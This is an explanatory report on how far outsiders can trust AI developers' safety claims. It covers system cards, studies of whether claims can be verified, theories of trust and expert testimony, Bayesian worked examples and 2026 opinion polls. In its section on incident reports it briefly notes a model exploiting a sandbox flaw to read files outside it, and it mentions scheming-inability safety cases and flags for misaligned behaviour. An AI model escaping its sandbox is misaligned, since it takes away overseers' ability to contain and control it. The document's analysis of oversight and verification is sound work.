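# Public trust in AI developers' safety claims and willingness to share audit data

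## What are outsiders asked to believe, and what data are they asked to share?

AI developers, the companies that build and release advanced AI models, regularly publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, or the company's way of managing it, keeps some risk acceptably low. Many of these claims appear in system cards, the long technical documents that developers release alongside new models. Officials, customers, academics and ordinary users read the claims or hear about them second-hand, but very few can repeat the tests behind them, so they have to decide how far to trust the company. Some are also asked to share data, because an evaluation may need their test questions, chat records or reports of things going wrong. This material, together with the outputs and results that evaluations produce, is audit data.

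### A safety claim from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains a typical safety claim. On the automation of AI research, the company wrote, "we continue to assess the model's risk as low". The concern is that an AI able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's reasons were that the model remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that its effect on the pace of internal research is in line with current trends. Anthropic added that outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced consistent findings.

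Readers can check some of this because Anthropic published its threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI. It also admits that it is less confident than in earlier reports, partly because recent models exceed what its most concrete tests can measure.

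The evidence is much harder for outsiders to get. To judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its research staff, Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience of using the model, and quoted no specific examples. It also ran an internal test called CoBench, which gives the model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because they do not have the code or the messages.

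On acceleration, the card gives a capability index of 161.98 for Mythos 5.1 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00), against 160.73 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic calculates the index from internal benchmark results. It adapted the index from a public one, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the more direct measures of research speed, but the company removed many of them from the public version because it considered them sensitive. Anthropic also limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the model it tested, to vetted users. The public gets Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and more safeguards.

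METR's staff tentatively concluded that the model's capabilities were not enough for full automation or drastic acceleration, so Anthropic's word "consistent" is fair. But they also reported that one result, on a constrained version of a public contest in AI research, fitted an above-trend increase in some relevant capabilities, which is slightly at odds with "in line with current trends". A footnote adds that they had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Someone who read only the executive summary could easily think that METR had checked the threshold decision.

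### How common the gap is

More than one company asks outsiders to accept safety claims without the underlying data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Outsiders do not have these tasks. In a separate post, OpenAI wrote that it believes Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient under its own framework.

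Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury assessed whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information the developer had released with it, and scored it on a six-field reproducibility rubric built for the study. Only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and lack of access to the developer's evaluation setting.

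Anthropic's September claim has all of these problems. "Low" has no number attached, the card does not explain how the company gathered and weighed its staff's impressions, and CoBench runs on private code.

The 21% amounts to about thirteen claims, and sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 13% to 33%. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. More importantly, the figure describes what readers can find out, not how often developers are wrong, because a claim that no outsider can verify may still be true.

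A larger study had similar results. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims on a three-point scale, drawing on 68 model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Safety claims did worse than the other kinds. Mahule rated 26.3% of them as well supported, compared with 38.1% of all claims, and found no substantiation for 28.1% of them. The two studies' headline percentages should not be compared, because "well supported" is a different standard from "directly verifiable" and many model cards on Hugging Face are unrelated to the leading developers.

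*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark scores, which are descriptive, from claims that a model is safe enough to release, which are judgements. To test a judgement, a reader needs the reasoning as well as the score. For example, when a developer reports that outside testers found its model gave no meaningful help with weapons above a set threshold, a reader would need the testers' protocol, the scope of the test set and the rationale for the threshold. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never publish the protocol or the rationale. They call the overall pattern an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences come with the least reproducible evidence. Theirs is a position paper, and it ranks claims by judgement rather than by a count.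 They also concede that some material should stay private, since publishing a test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon.

Reviewers at the Norwegian research institute Simula report in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large amounts of computing power or settings that the public interface does not offer. Comparing system cards, they found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic as more forthcoming than either on some points.

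Even full disclosure would not guarantee that a company's tests support its claims. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, recommend asking what a company is claiming, what it tested and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but is weak evidence of general reasoning. The same problem applies to CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of old engineering faults. That is only part of a researcher's job, so a high score would not prove that a model could replace a researcher. Anthropic uses the test more cautiously, treating a low score as evidence that a model could not replace a researcher, but this still depends on whether the company set the 85% threshold correctly.

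### Trust and what it rests on

People who cannot check a claim can still form a view of whoever is making it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives the most widely used account of how they do this. It defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it.

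A developer is trustworthy if it deserves people's trust, but people can trust a careless company or distrust a careful one. Reputation is what people believe about a developer based on its past conduct, such as whether its earlier safety claims held up. Status is standing that comes from rank, fame or credentials, regardless of conduct. A new laboratory founded by celebrated scientists has status on its first day but almost no reputation. Outsiders may use either to judge whether a developer is trustworthy, but only reputation gives them any information about how it has behaved.

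In the 1995 model, trust rests on three perceptions of the other party, together with the truster's own general readiness to trust people.

Ability is competence in the domain at stake. A developer can be very good at building models but much worse at measuring what they do. Anthropic wrote in the September card that its indicators of research acceleration lag, and that it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration. A reader who thinks the company is perfectly honest could still doubt its conclusion for that reason.

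Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive. OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a competitive market, so it is some evidence of concern for other people. But a company worried only about its own liability might do the same, and its motive is harder for outsiders to see than the delay itself.

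Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable, which includes keeping one's own published rules. Whether Anthropic does so is disputed. In November 2026 it released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of gaslighting its readers and pointed to a days-old METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. In September the company had set the threshold at a sustained factor of 2. The central estimate is just below that and the upper end well above it, so the estimate alone does not prove that Anthropic broke its rule. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons and, tentatively, with its view of misalignment risk, but questioned whether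 the company was applying its own standard candidly, a concern that better test scores would not address.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were writing about people who work together in organisations and learn about each other through repeated dealings. Most people will never deal with a developer's safety team, and they learn about its conduct, if at all, from the news. The three perceptions probably still matter to the public, but people have much less evidence to base them on.

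The 1995 model also separates trust from the act of taking a risk, which matters for how researchers measure trust. In a poll, people report how much they trust AI companies, which shows how common each attitude is but not what produced it. In a vignette experiment, participants judge short invented descriptions whose details the researcher varies at random. If participants believe the same safety claim more when the text names an outside tester, the researcher can attribute the difference to the tester. A conjoint experiment varies many such details at once (the tester, the funder, the company's record) to estimate how much each one affects participants' judgments.

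### Who hands audit data to whom

Sharing data usually exposes a person or an organisation to more harm than believing a claim in a system card does. People and organisations share audit data in four main ways, and each exposes them to a different risk.

Test writers give questions and answers to developers. For the September card, Anthropic used virology tasks that it had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two other firms, and an RNA design challenge from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which had given the challenge to 57 skilled people since 2018. The main risk for the writer is that the questions end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill, and years of human comparison data then lose their value. The writer may never find out. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which no major developer adequately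 disclosed the overlap between its training and test data. As a defence, the writer can keep some test material from the developer, called a holdout set, so that somebody can check the results independently. Test writers also become associated with the developer's later claims, and some object when they learn late who is paying, as happened with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded.

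Users give researchers records of their own experience, either by voluntarily giving their data to a study, which is called data donation, or by reporting a single bad output. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a platform where users report AI behaviour they consider harmful on a forum that other people can read and discuss. Other users then judge whether a report is clear and whether they can see why its author found the behaviour harmful. Users mostly risk their privacy. A chat history can reveal an illness or a quarrel at work, and it may name other people who never agreed to take part.

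Developers give evaluators access and internal information, usually because a company that tests itself has an incentive to report good news. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommends third-party auditing partly for this reason. For Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. It also used a source that it could not disclose. How much a developer shares can differ a good deal from one evaluation to another. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) refers readers to a separate assessment for its broader view of research automation at Anthropic, because that assessment drew on much more internal information. A developer that shares such information risks leaks of trade secrets or of details useful to attackers, as well as a published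 verdict that it dislikes.

Organisations also share incident reports with one another. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic published the incident and rated its severity as low. Such reports can change a company's conclusions. In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", and it kept that rating in the September card. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. An organisation that discloses an incident may face embarrassment or legal claims and may reveal its weaknesses to rivals and attackers, while others get much of the benefit.

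## When is it reasonable to believe a developer about its own safety?

Believing things without seeing the evidence is normal and often rational. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher Hardwig (1985), begins with a list of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He has no evidence for either, but he has reasons to think that other people do. He describes this as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons concern A, for example that A has done the necessary research. They don't strengthen the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

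Hardwig thinks a person can rationally believe an expert even if that person could never do the research, judge its quality or understand it. His extreme example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one of the five groups that analysed the results spent about 60 more. Many of the authors could not have explained where a particular number in the paper came from. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself, because anyone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

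On this view a developer's own staff look like the right people to defer to, since they have usually studied the model longest and with the most access. But Hardwig says a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or covering for colleagues, or won't admit a mistake. He thinks these suspicions matter less between peers, because peers can test each other's arguments and will find out who is biased. Outsiders mostly can't test safety claims this way. A professor of machine learning cannot rerun Anthropic's CoBench any more than a journalist can, so in this respect the professor is a layperson too, and both ultimately rely on people inside the company.

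### Aiming for well-placed trust

The philosopher O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, thinks people should try to place trust well, which includes refusing it to those who don't deserve it. On this view, increasing public trust is the wrong goal for developers. People also need to be specific about what they trust someone to do. O'Neill might trust her family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, a reader might accept a developer's benchmark scores while doubting its judgement that the overall risk is low.

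O'Neill argues that to place trust well, people need information they can trace to a source and check. Publishing more material does not guarantee this, and too much unsorted detail can leave readers more confused. She also regards deception, rather than secrecy, as the real threat to trust. Families and doctors, for example, keep secrets without deceiving anyone. This is a fair defence of a developer that withholds a test of weapons knowledge, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company has withheld something because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

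### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. For an AI developer, track record corresponds to reputation, interests largely to funding, and credentials to status. Unlike Goldman's novice, readers of a system card often have to decide how far to believe one account without a rival account to compare it with.

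Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although it isn't obvious how a novice who can't judge an expert's current answer could judge the old ones. He replies that some answers become checkable with time. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that the rest of us don't.

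Claims about rare disasters are seldom tested this way. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless developer's has a 1 in 100 chance. The year will probably pass without a catastrophe from either model (the chances are 99.99% and 99%), so a quiet year does little to show which is safer, even though one is a hundred times more dangerous.

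Outsiders can learn more from whether a developer keeps its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades companies on specific commitments. One indicator is whether a company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers its AI systems. Anyone can look that up. It is harder to see from outside whether the company meets another indicator, limiting access to model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) to staff who need them. A good score is evidence of integrity, but not of ability.

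A developer's reputation for safety can also outlast the people who earned it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions. It treats internal safety work as necessary, but not as a reliable signal to outsiders on its own.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He stresses that bias does not require lying, since a financial stake can distort an honest person's judgement. Still, the gap does not show how much of the difference was bias, because companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising. It also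 comes from medicine, where outsiders can often study the same drug for themselves. With an unreleased AI model there may be no independent study to compare, which makes the developer's interest harder to correct for. (How people actually react on learning who paid is an experimental question.)

Readers can misuse evidence of bias by looking for it only in developers. A critic may have a book to sell, and an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice who seeks a second opinion will find the same bias.

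In his account, credentials are a form of agreement in which the certifying body vouches that someone has mastered the methods and facts it considers basic. They are only as reliable as the certifier's knowledge, and only in the relevant field. A prize for building neural networks is little evidence that the winner can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Prominent safety procedures can have a similar effect. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that practices built around red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment helped make safety claims acceptable, even though the underlying tools test trustworthiness only imperfectly and cannot guarantee it.

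Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would agree with the first equally often whether the first was right or wrong. In the extreme case of a guru with devoted followers, the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Twenty news stories that repeat a developer's system card likewise add nothing to the card. A second opinion counts only to the extent that the person giving it might have caught a mistake, either by collecting separate evidence or by critically examining the developer's reasoning.

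The remaining option is to judge the experts' arguments. Novices may not be able to follow these, but Goldman suggests they can notice when one expert keeps answering objections and the other never does. He admits that a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are. A company can also ignore its critics altogether, and its silence may mean only that its lawyers advised it not to respond.

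### Why saying "safe" tells people so little

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to explain when such messages are informative. Her employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. In their first case, Sally wants the same thing because she would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can learn her ability by asking her.

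In the second case, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. Her payoff from it is 2 either way, while the easier job gives her 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. She would therefore always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. If the employer initially thinks high and low ability are equally likely, its best choice is always to give her the easier job. Sally then misses out on the demanding job even if her ability is high, because she would have made the same claim if it were low.

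A developer wants people to believe its model is safe whether or not it is. O'Neill makes the general point in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because an obviously unreliable commitment fails at once.

A developer's interests partly coincide with the public's, because a developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers. Farrell and Rabin describe a case like this, based on earlier work by Crawford and Sobel. Sally, a job applicant, wants the employer to think her ability is somewhat higher than it is, but not so high that she gets a job she can't do. A precise claim would not be credible, because she would always exaggerate slightly. A rough claim can be credible if the next category up would overstate her ability by more than she wants. The more her interests differ from the employer's, the rougher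 the categories have to be. This may be a reason to give some weight to vague ratings such as "low" and "very low", provided that choosing the wrong one would do the developer real harm.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is safe. The developer would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. If the developer says the model is safe, how much should the reader's belief change?

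This is easiest to calculate with odds. An 80% belief that the model is safe means odds of 4 to 1. The reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the claim if the model is safe divided by the chance of hearing it if the model is unsafe. Here those chances are 99% and 90%, so the ratio is 1.1, the new odds are 4.4 to 1, and the belief rises only to about 81%.

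A warning from the same developer would change the reader's belief far more. The developer would say "not safe" 1% of the time about a safe model and 10% of the time about an unsafe one, a ratio of 0.1. The odds fall to 0.4 to 1, and the reader's belief drops from 80% to about 29%. Statements that hurt the speaker are often more informative because people rarely make them unless they are true.

Suppose the reader hears from an auditor instead of the developer. The auditor passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a safe model is 4.75 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. After a pass, the odds that the model is safe rise from 4:1 to 19:1, and the reader's belief that it is safe rises from 80% to 95%.

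That result depends heavily on the 20% pass rate for unsafe models. A captured auditor, meaning one that has come to serve the developer's interests, would probably pass more of them. The table varies only this rate, holding the pass rate for safe models at 95%.

| Unsafe models that the auditor passes | Belief that the model is safe after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 17% |
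| 20% | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |

If the auditor passes about 86% of unsafe models, a pass is no better evidence of safety than the developer's own word. If it passes 95% of them, a pass is no evidence of safety at all, because the auditor passes safe models at the same rate.

The last column assumes that the auditor still fails 5% of safe models, but a captured auditor might be reluctant to fail any model. If it failed only 1% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, a fail would lower the reader's belief that the model is safe to about 17%, the same as a fail from the strictest auditor in the table. Readers can therefore reasonably take a fail from such an auditor seriously even if they ignore its passes.

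The example also treats the auditor's verdict separately from the developer's claim. If the auditor reached its verdict independently, the reader can multiply the two ratios, which gives a belief of just over 95%. But if the auditor merely repeated whatever the developer said, its agreement adds nothing, as in Goldman's case of the guru, and the belief stays at about 81%.

An honest auditor can still be wrong often. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims covertly. It concludes that such a review is only as useful as the information, structure and access that the developer provides. It recommends, for instance, that developers explain why they think a test result will carry over to real use. Without that explanation,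 honest reviewers could miss a serious gap. The incentives of auditors paid by developers are a further problem.

The test may also be too weak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 attempts with one that does so once in 2,000. A run of 520 attempts with no harmful output favours the safer model by only about 1.3 to 1. A reader who was 80% confident of having the safer model would become about 84% confident. A single harmful output in the same run would instead lower the reader's confidence from 80% to about 72%. The imbalance between these two effects is larger for rarer harms, which include many that people worry about most.

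### Claims that cost something

A careful developer can't prove that it is careful just by saying so. It can instead do something that a careless developer would lose too much by doing. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it later backed down. One example is a public commitment to test models, which CSET calls "tying hands". CSET classes large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start.

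Spending alone, however, is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a rich but careless company can afford a testing facility as easily as a careful one. To be strong evidence, an action has to be riskier for a company with something to hide. Suppose a developer promises, before an outside evaluation starts, to publish the full report whatever it finds. A company that expects bad results has much more to lose from this promise. If 60% of developers with safe models would make it and only 15% of those with unsafe models would (these figures are again invented), the promise would raise the reader's belief that the model is safe from 80% to about 94%, nearly as much as the auditor's pass did.

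A developer's safety promise is credible only if breaking it would hurt the developer. A developer that can rewrite its own safety framework after a bad result is only weakly bound by it. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. Two of the twelve authors worked at OpenAI, which makes their recommendation of outside checks on developers a little more persuasive.

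In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that insurance would make understating risk less attractive, because insurers set premiums according to risk and can refuse to cover some of it. An insurer that believed a false safety claim would lose its own money. Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept that this market is immature, and that insurers struggle to assess opaque systems and failures that could spread across many industries at once.

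Admissions can also hurt the developer that makes them. In August, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". This probably displeased some customers, which is a reason to believe its staff had become less certain. But some admissions benefit the company. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also publicity for its abilities, and admitting a small fault may make a larger claim more convincing. It helps to ask whether the developer would have preferred people not to believe the admission.

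### The case against blanket distrust

The main reason not to disregard everything a developer says is that much of it is true, even though its reassurances are weak evidence. Take 1,000 models like the one in the example, of which 800 are safe. Their developers would call 972 of them safe and would be right about 792. Someone who assumed that every such claim was false would be wrong about four times out of five. Someone who disregarded everything the developers said would also miss their 28 warnings, 20 of which would be correct.

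Misplaced distrust can do damage. O'Neill compares the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with the parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it was more dangerous than measles, and so exposed their own and other people's children to the disease.

Discounting a developer's safety claim is different from believing the opposite. If a reader is 80% confident that the claim is true before hearing an uninformative reassurance, they should stay at 80% afterward, not drop to 40%. Farrell and Rabin think people mostly treat talk this way already. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In Farrell and Rabin's models, ignoring all talk is always a consistent strategy, but they call it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie.

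This reply depends on where the 80% came from. If the reader got it from the developer's earlier reassurances, they have counted the same weak evidence twice. Someone who started at 30% would reach only 32% after the developer's claim and 67% after the auditor's pass, so two reasonable people could still disagree after seeing the same audit.

They could also agree on the odds but act differently because they have different amounts to gain or lose. If relying on a model brings a gain when it is safe and a loss when it is unsafe, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when the odds of safety are higher than the loss divided by the gain. After the developer's claim alone, the odds are 4.4 to 1. That may be plenty for somebody who wants help with emails, but a hospital that could lose a hundred times what it stands to gain would need odds above 100 to 1, so even the auditor's 19 to 1 would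 be too low.

A harder version of the objection is that suspicion changes what developers say. If every admission causes a scandal, companies will make fewer of them. In the example, developers of unsafe models gave a warning 10% of the time. If that fell to 1%, the same rate as for safe models, neither a warning nor a reassurance would be evidence of whether a model was safe. Outsiders can reduce this risk by judging the model separately from the company's reporting. An admission should usually make them less confident in the model, but it can also be a reason to give more weight to the company's other reports.

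## How much do people trust AI companies, and does that change after incidents?

Few Americans say they trust AI companies, although the share depends heavily on the question. In four surveys published in 2026, between 15% and 33% of people gave a trusting answer. The questions were mostly about the companies' general conduct, and someone with a low opinion of the industry could still believe a particular safety claim.

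### The 2026 polls

Americans are especially negative about the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults from September 30, 45% had no trust at all in them and 29% had "not so much", for a total of 74% with little or none. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23. In the survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", with 38% answering "not too much" and 21% "none". A quarter had "some" confidence, 8% had more than that, and 6% weren't sure. A larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

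In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The question covered any business that uses AI, so some respondents may have had in mind a bank with a chatbot or an employer with hiring software, rather than AI developers.

The lowest figure comes from a survey that the AI developer Anthropic (2026) commissioned from YouGov, which polled 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI. That was lower than for any other institution in the survey, including the federal government (20%), international bodies (20%) and state and local government (19%), and far below independent experts (43%). The 85% who did not say they trusted AI companies include people who answered "don't know"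 or skipped the question, so not all of them distrusted the companies.

Anthropic has an interest in how such a survey turns out, but the result is unflattering to its industry, so the company is unlikely to have slanted the question to get it. Still, publishing the result probably did Anthropic little harm. The figure covers all AI companies, and Anthropic presented it alongside its own proposals for mandatory independent testing. A developer that wants to be seen as more careful than its rivals may even benefit from evidence that the public distrusts the industry. The huge sample reduces the sampling error to 0.6 points but can't correct for a badly worded question, and Anthropic's post paraphrases the trust question instead of quoting it. The better reason to accept the general picture is that Pew and Quinnipiac, which don't sell AI models, also found low trust.

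Anthropic also looked at the roughly 6% of people who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did. Using AI may have reassured them, or trusting people may adopt new technology sooner.

British opinion is similar. In YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five are not fans of the AI giants. Dislike isn't quite the same as distrust, however, since a person could resent AI companies for threatening jobs and still believe their test results.

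Polls covering many countries tend to measure trust in governments rather than companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. In the US, 31% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The figure was 32% in Japan, 39% in Great Britain, 54% globally, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. On the closest question about companies, 48% of people worldwide trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

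These numbers are weak evidence of whether people in Singapore find a developer's safety claims more believable than Americans do. Singaporeans might believe the claims more if they expect their government to catch a company that lies, but people can also trust a regulator because they think the companies need watching.

### Why the figures differ

A question about leaders can lead people to judge a few famous individuals. Someone might dislike a chief executive's politics and still think the company's engineers test its models carefully. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which surveyed Americans in November, probably encourages people to judge individuals, because the phrase "in general" makes the question about overall character.

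Anthropic's question was about power, which may be one reason the 15% figure is so low. Someone could accept a developer's test results and still want Congress to decide what the developer may build.

YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (September 25, 2026) asked Britons about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. The question names specific tasks, which brings it much closer to a safety claim, but it combines two of them. Someone who thinks companies can control their models in ordinary use but can't stop a determined hacker can't answer accurately. The question also covers only companies' ability, not whether they are honest about their results.

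Surveys need separate questions about AI companies' honesty and their concern for others. The statements in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) include one that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and another that they sincerely want to limit potential harms. In the 1995 model of trust, the first is about integrity and the second about benevolence. The top positive associations were more practical, such as access to information and help with scientific research. People can find a company useful without having much faith in what it tells them.

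Measured trust also depends on which answers count as trust. Among Pew's respondents, 33% trusted AI companies if "some" confidence counts, but only 8% did if it doesn't. Gallup and Quinnipiac both count "some" as trust, so 33% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs, though "some" confidence is a fairly weak endorsement.

Pew's questions about the US government show how much the way a question is asked can affect the answers. In a spring 2025 Pew survey covered in the Stanford report, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. On Pew's other question, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI in August 2024, and 67% did in February 2026. Distrust is unlikely to have fallen that far and risen again within eighteen months, so most of the gap probably comes from how Pew asked the questions.

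Question wording can change whether people rate companies or the government higher. Companies rated slightly higher in Pew's February survey and slightly lower in Anthropic's. Pew asked about companies developing AI responsibly and the government regulating it, while Anthropic asked people to rate both on making decisions about AI. Someone who thinks companies build AI fairly well and Congress regulates it badly could still prefer that Congress make the decisions.

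### Who should judge whether a model is safe?

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) includes the question closest to the subject of safety claims. The polling firm surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, and asked, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Among those who chose one of the two, 32% picked Anthropic.

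The 56% may be the most important number. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which gives the full results, found that 90% of people had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model. Many respondents are unlikely to have had a view on how well Anthropic tests a product they hadn't heard of. By contrast, 98% of the people in Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey said how much they trusted AI company leaders. Most of them probably know little about how these companies test their models, so their answers are better evidence of a general attitude to the industry than of a judgement about its safety work.

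Verasight's question still doesn't measure how much people believe Anthropic about safety, because respondents had to choose between the company and the government. Someone who thinks Anthropic is right nine times out of ten and the government is right slightly more often would choose the government, and so would someone who thinks Anthropic always lies. They also couldn't choose an independent tester, although 89% of respondents in the same survey supported independent review of the most powerful systems.

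When Verasight asked a general question about who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. The government led by about three to one, compared with about two to one in the question about Anthropic. The people who knew enough to answer the specific question may have been more favourable to the company. The "final say" is also a matter of authority, and people may think an elected government should have it even when a company knows more.

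Many people already suspect AI companies of self-interest. When asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought both motives were equally strong, and 33% didn't know enough to say. This suspicion resembles Goldman's advice to consider an expert's interests. But people expect lobbying when companies propose laws, and they may be less suspicious of a test result.

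### Before and after the summer of 2026

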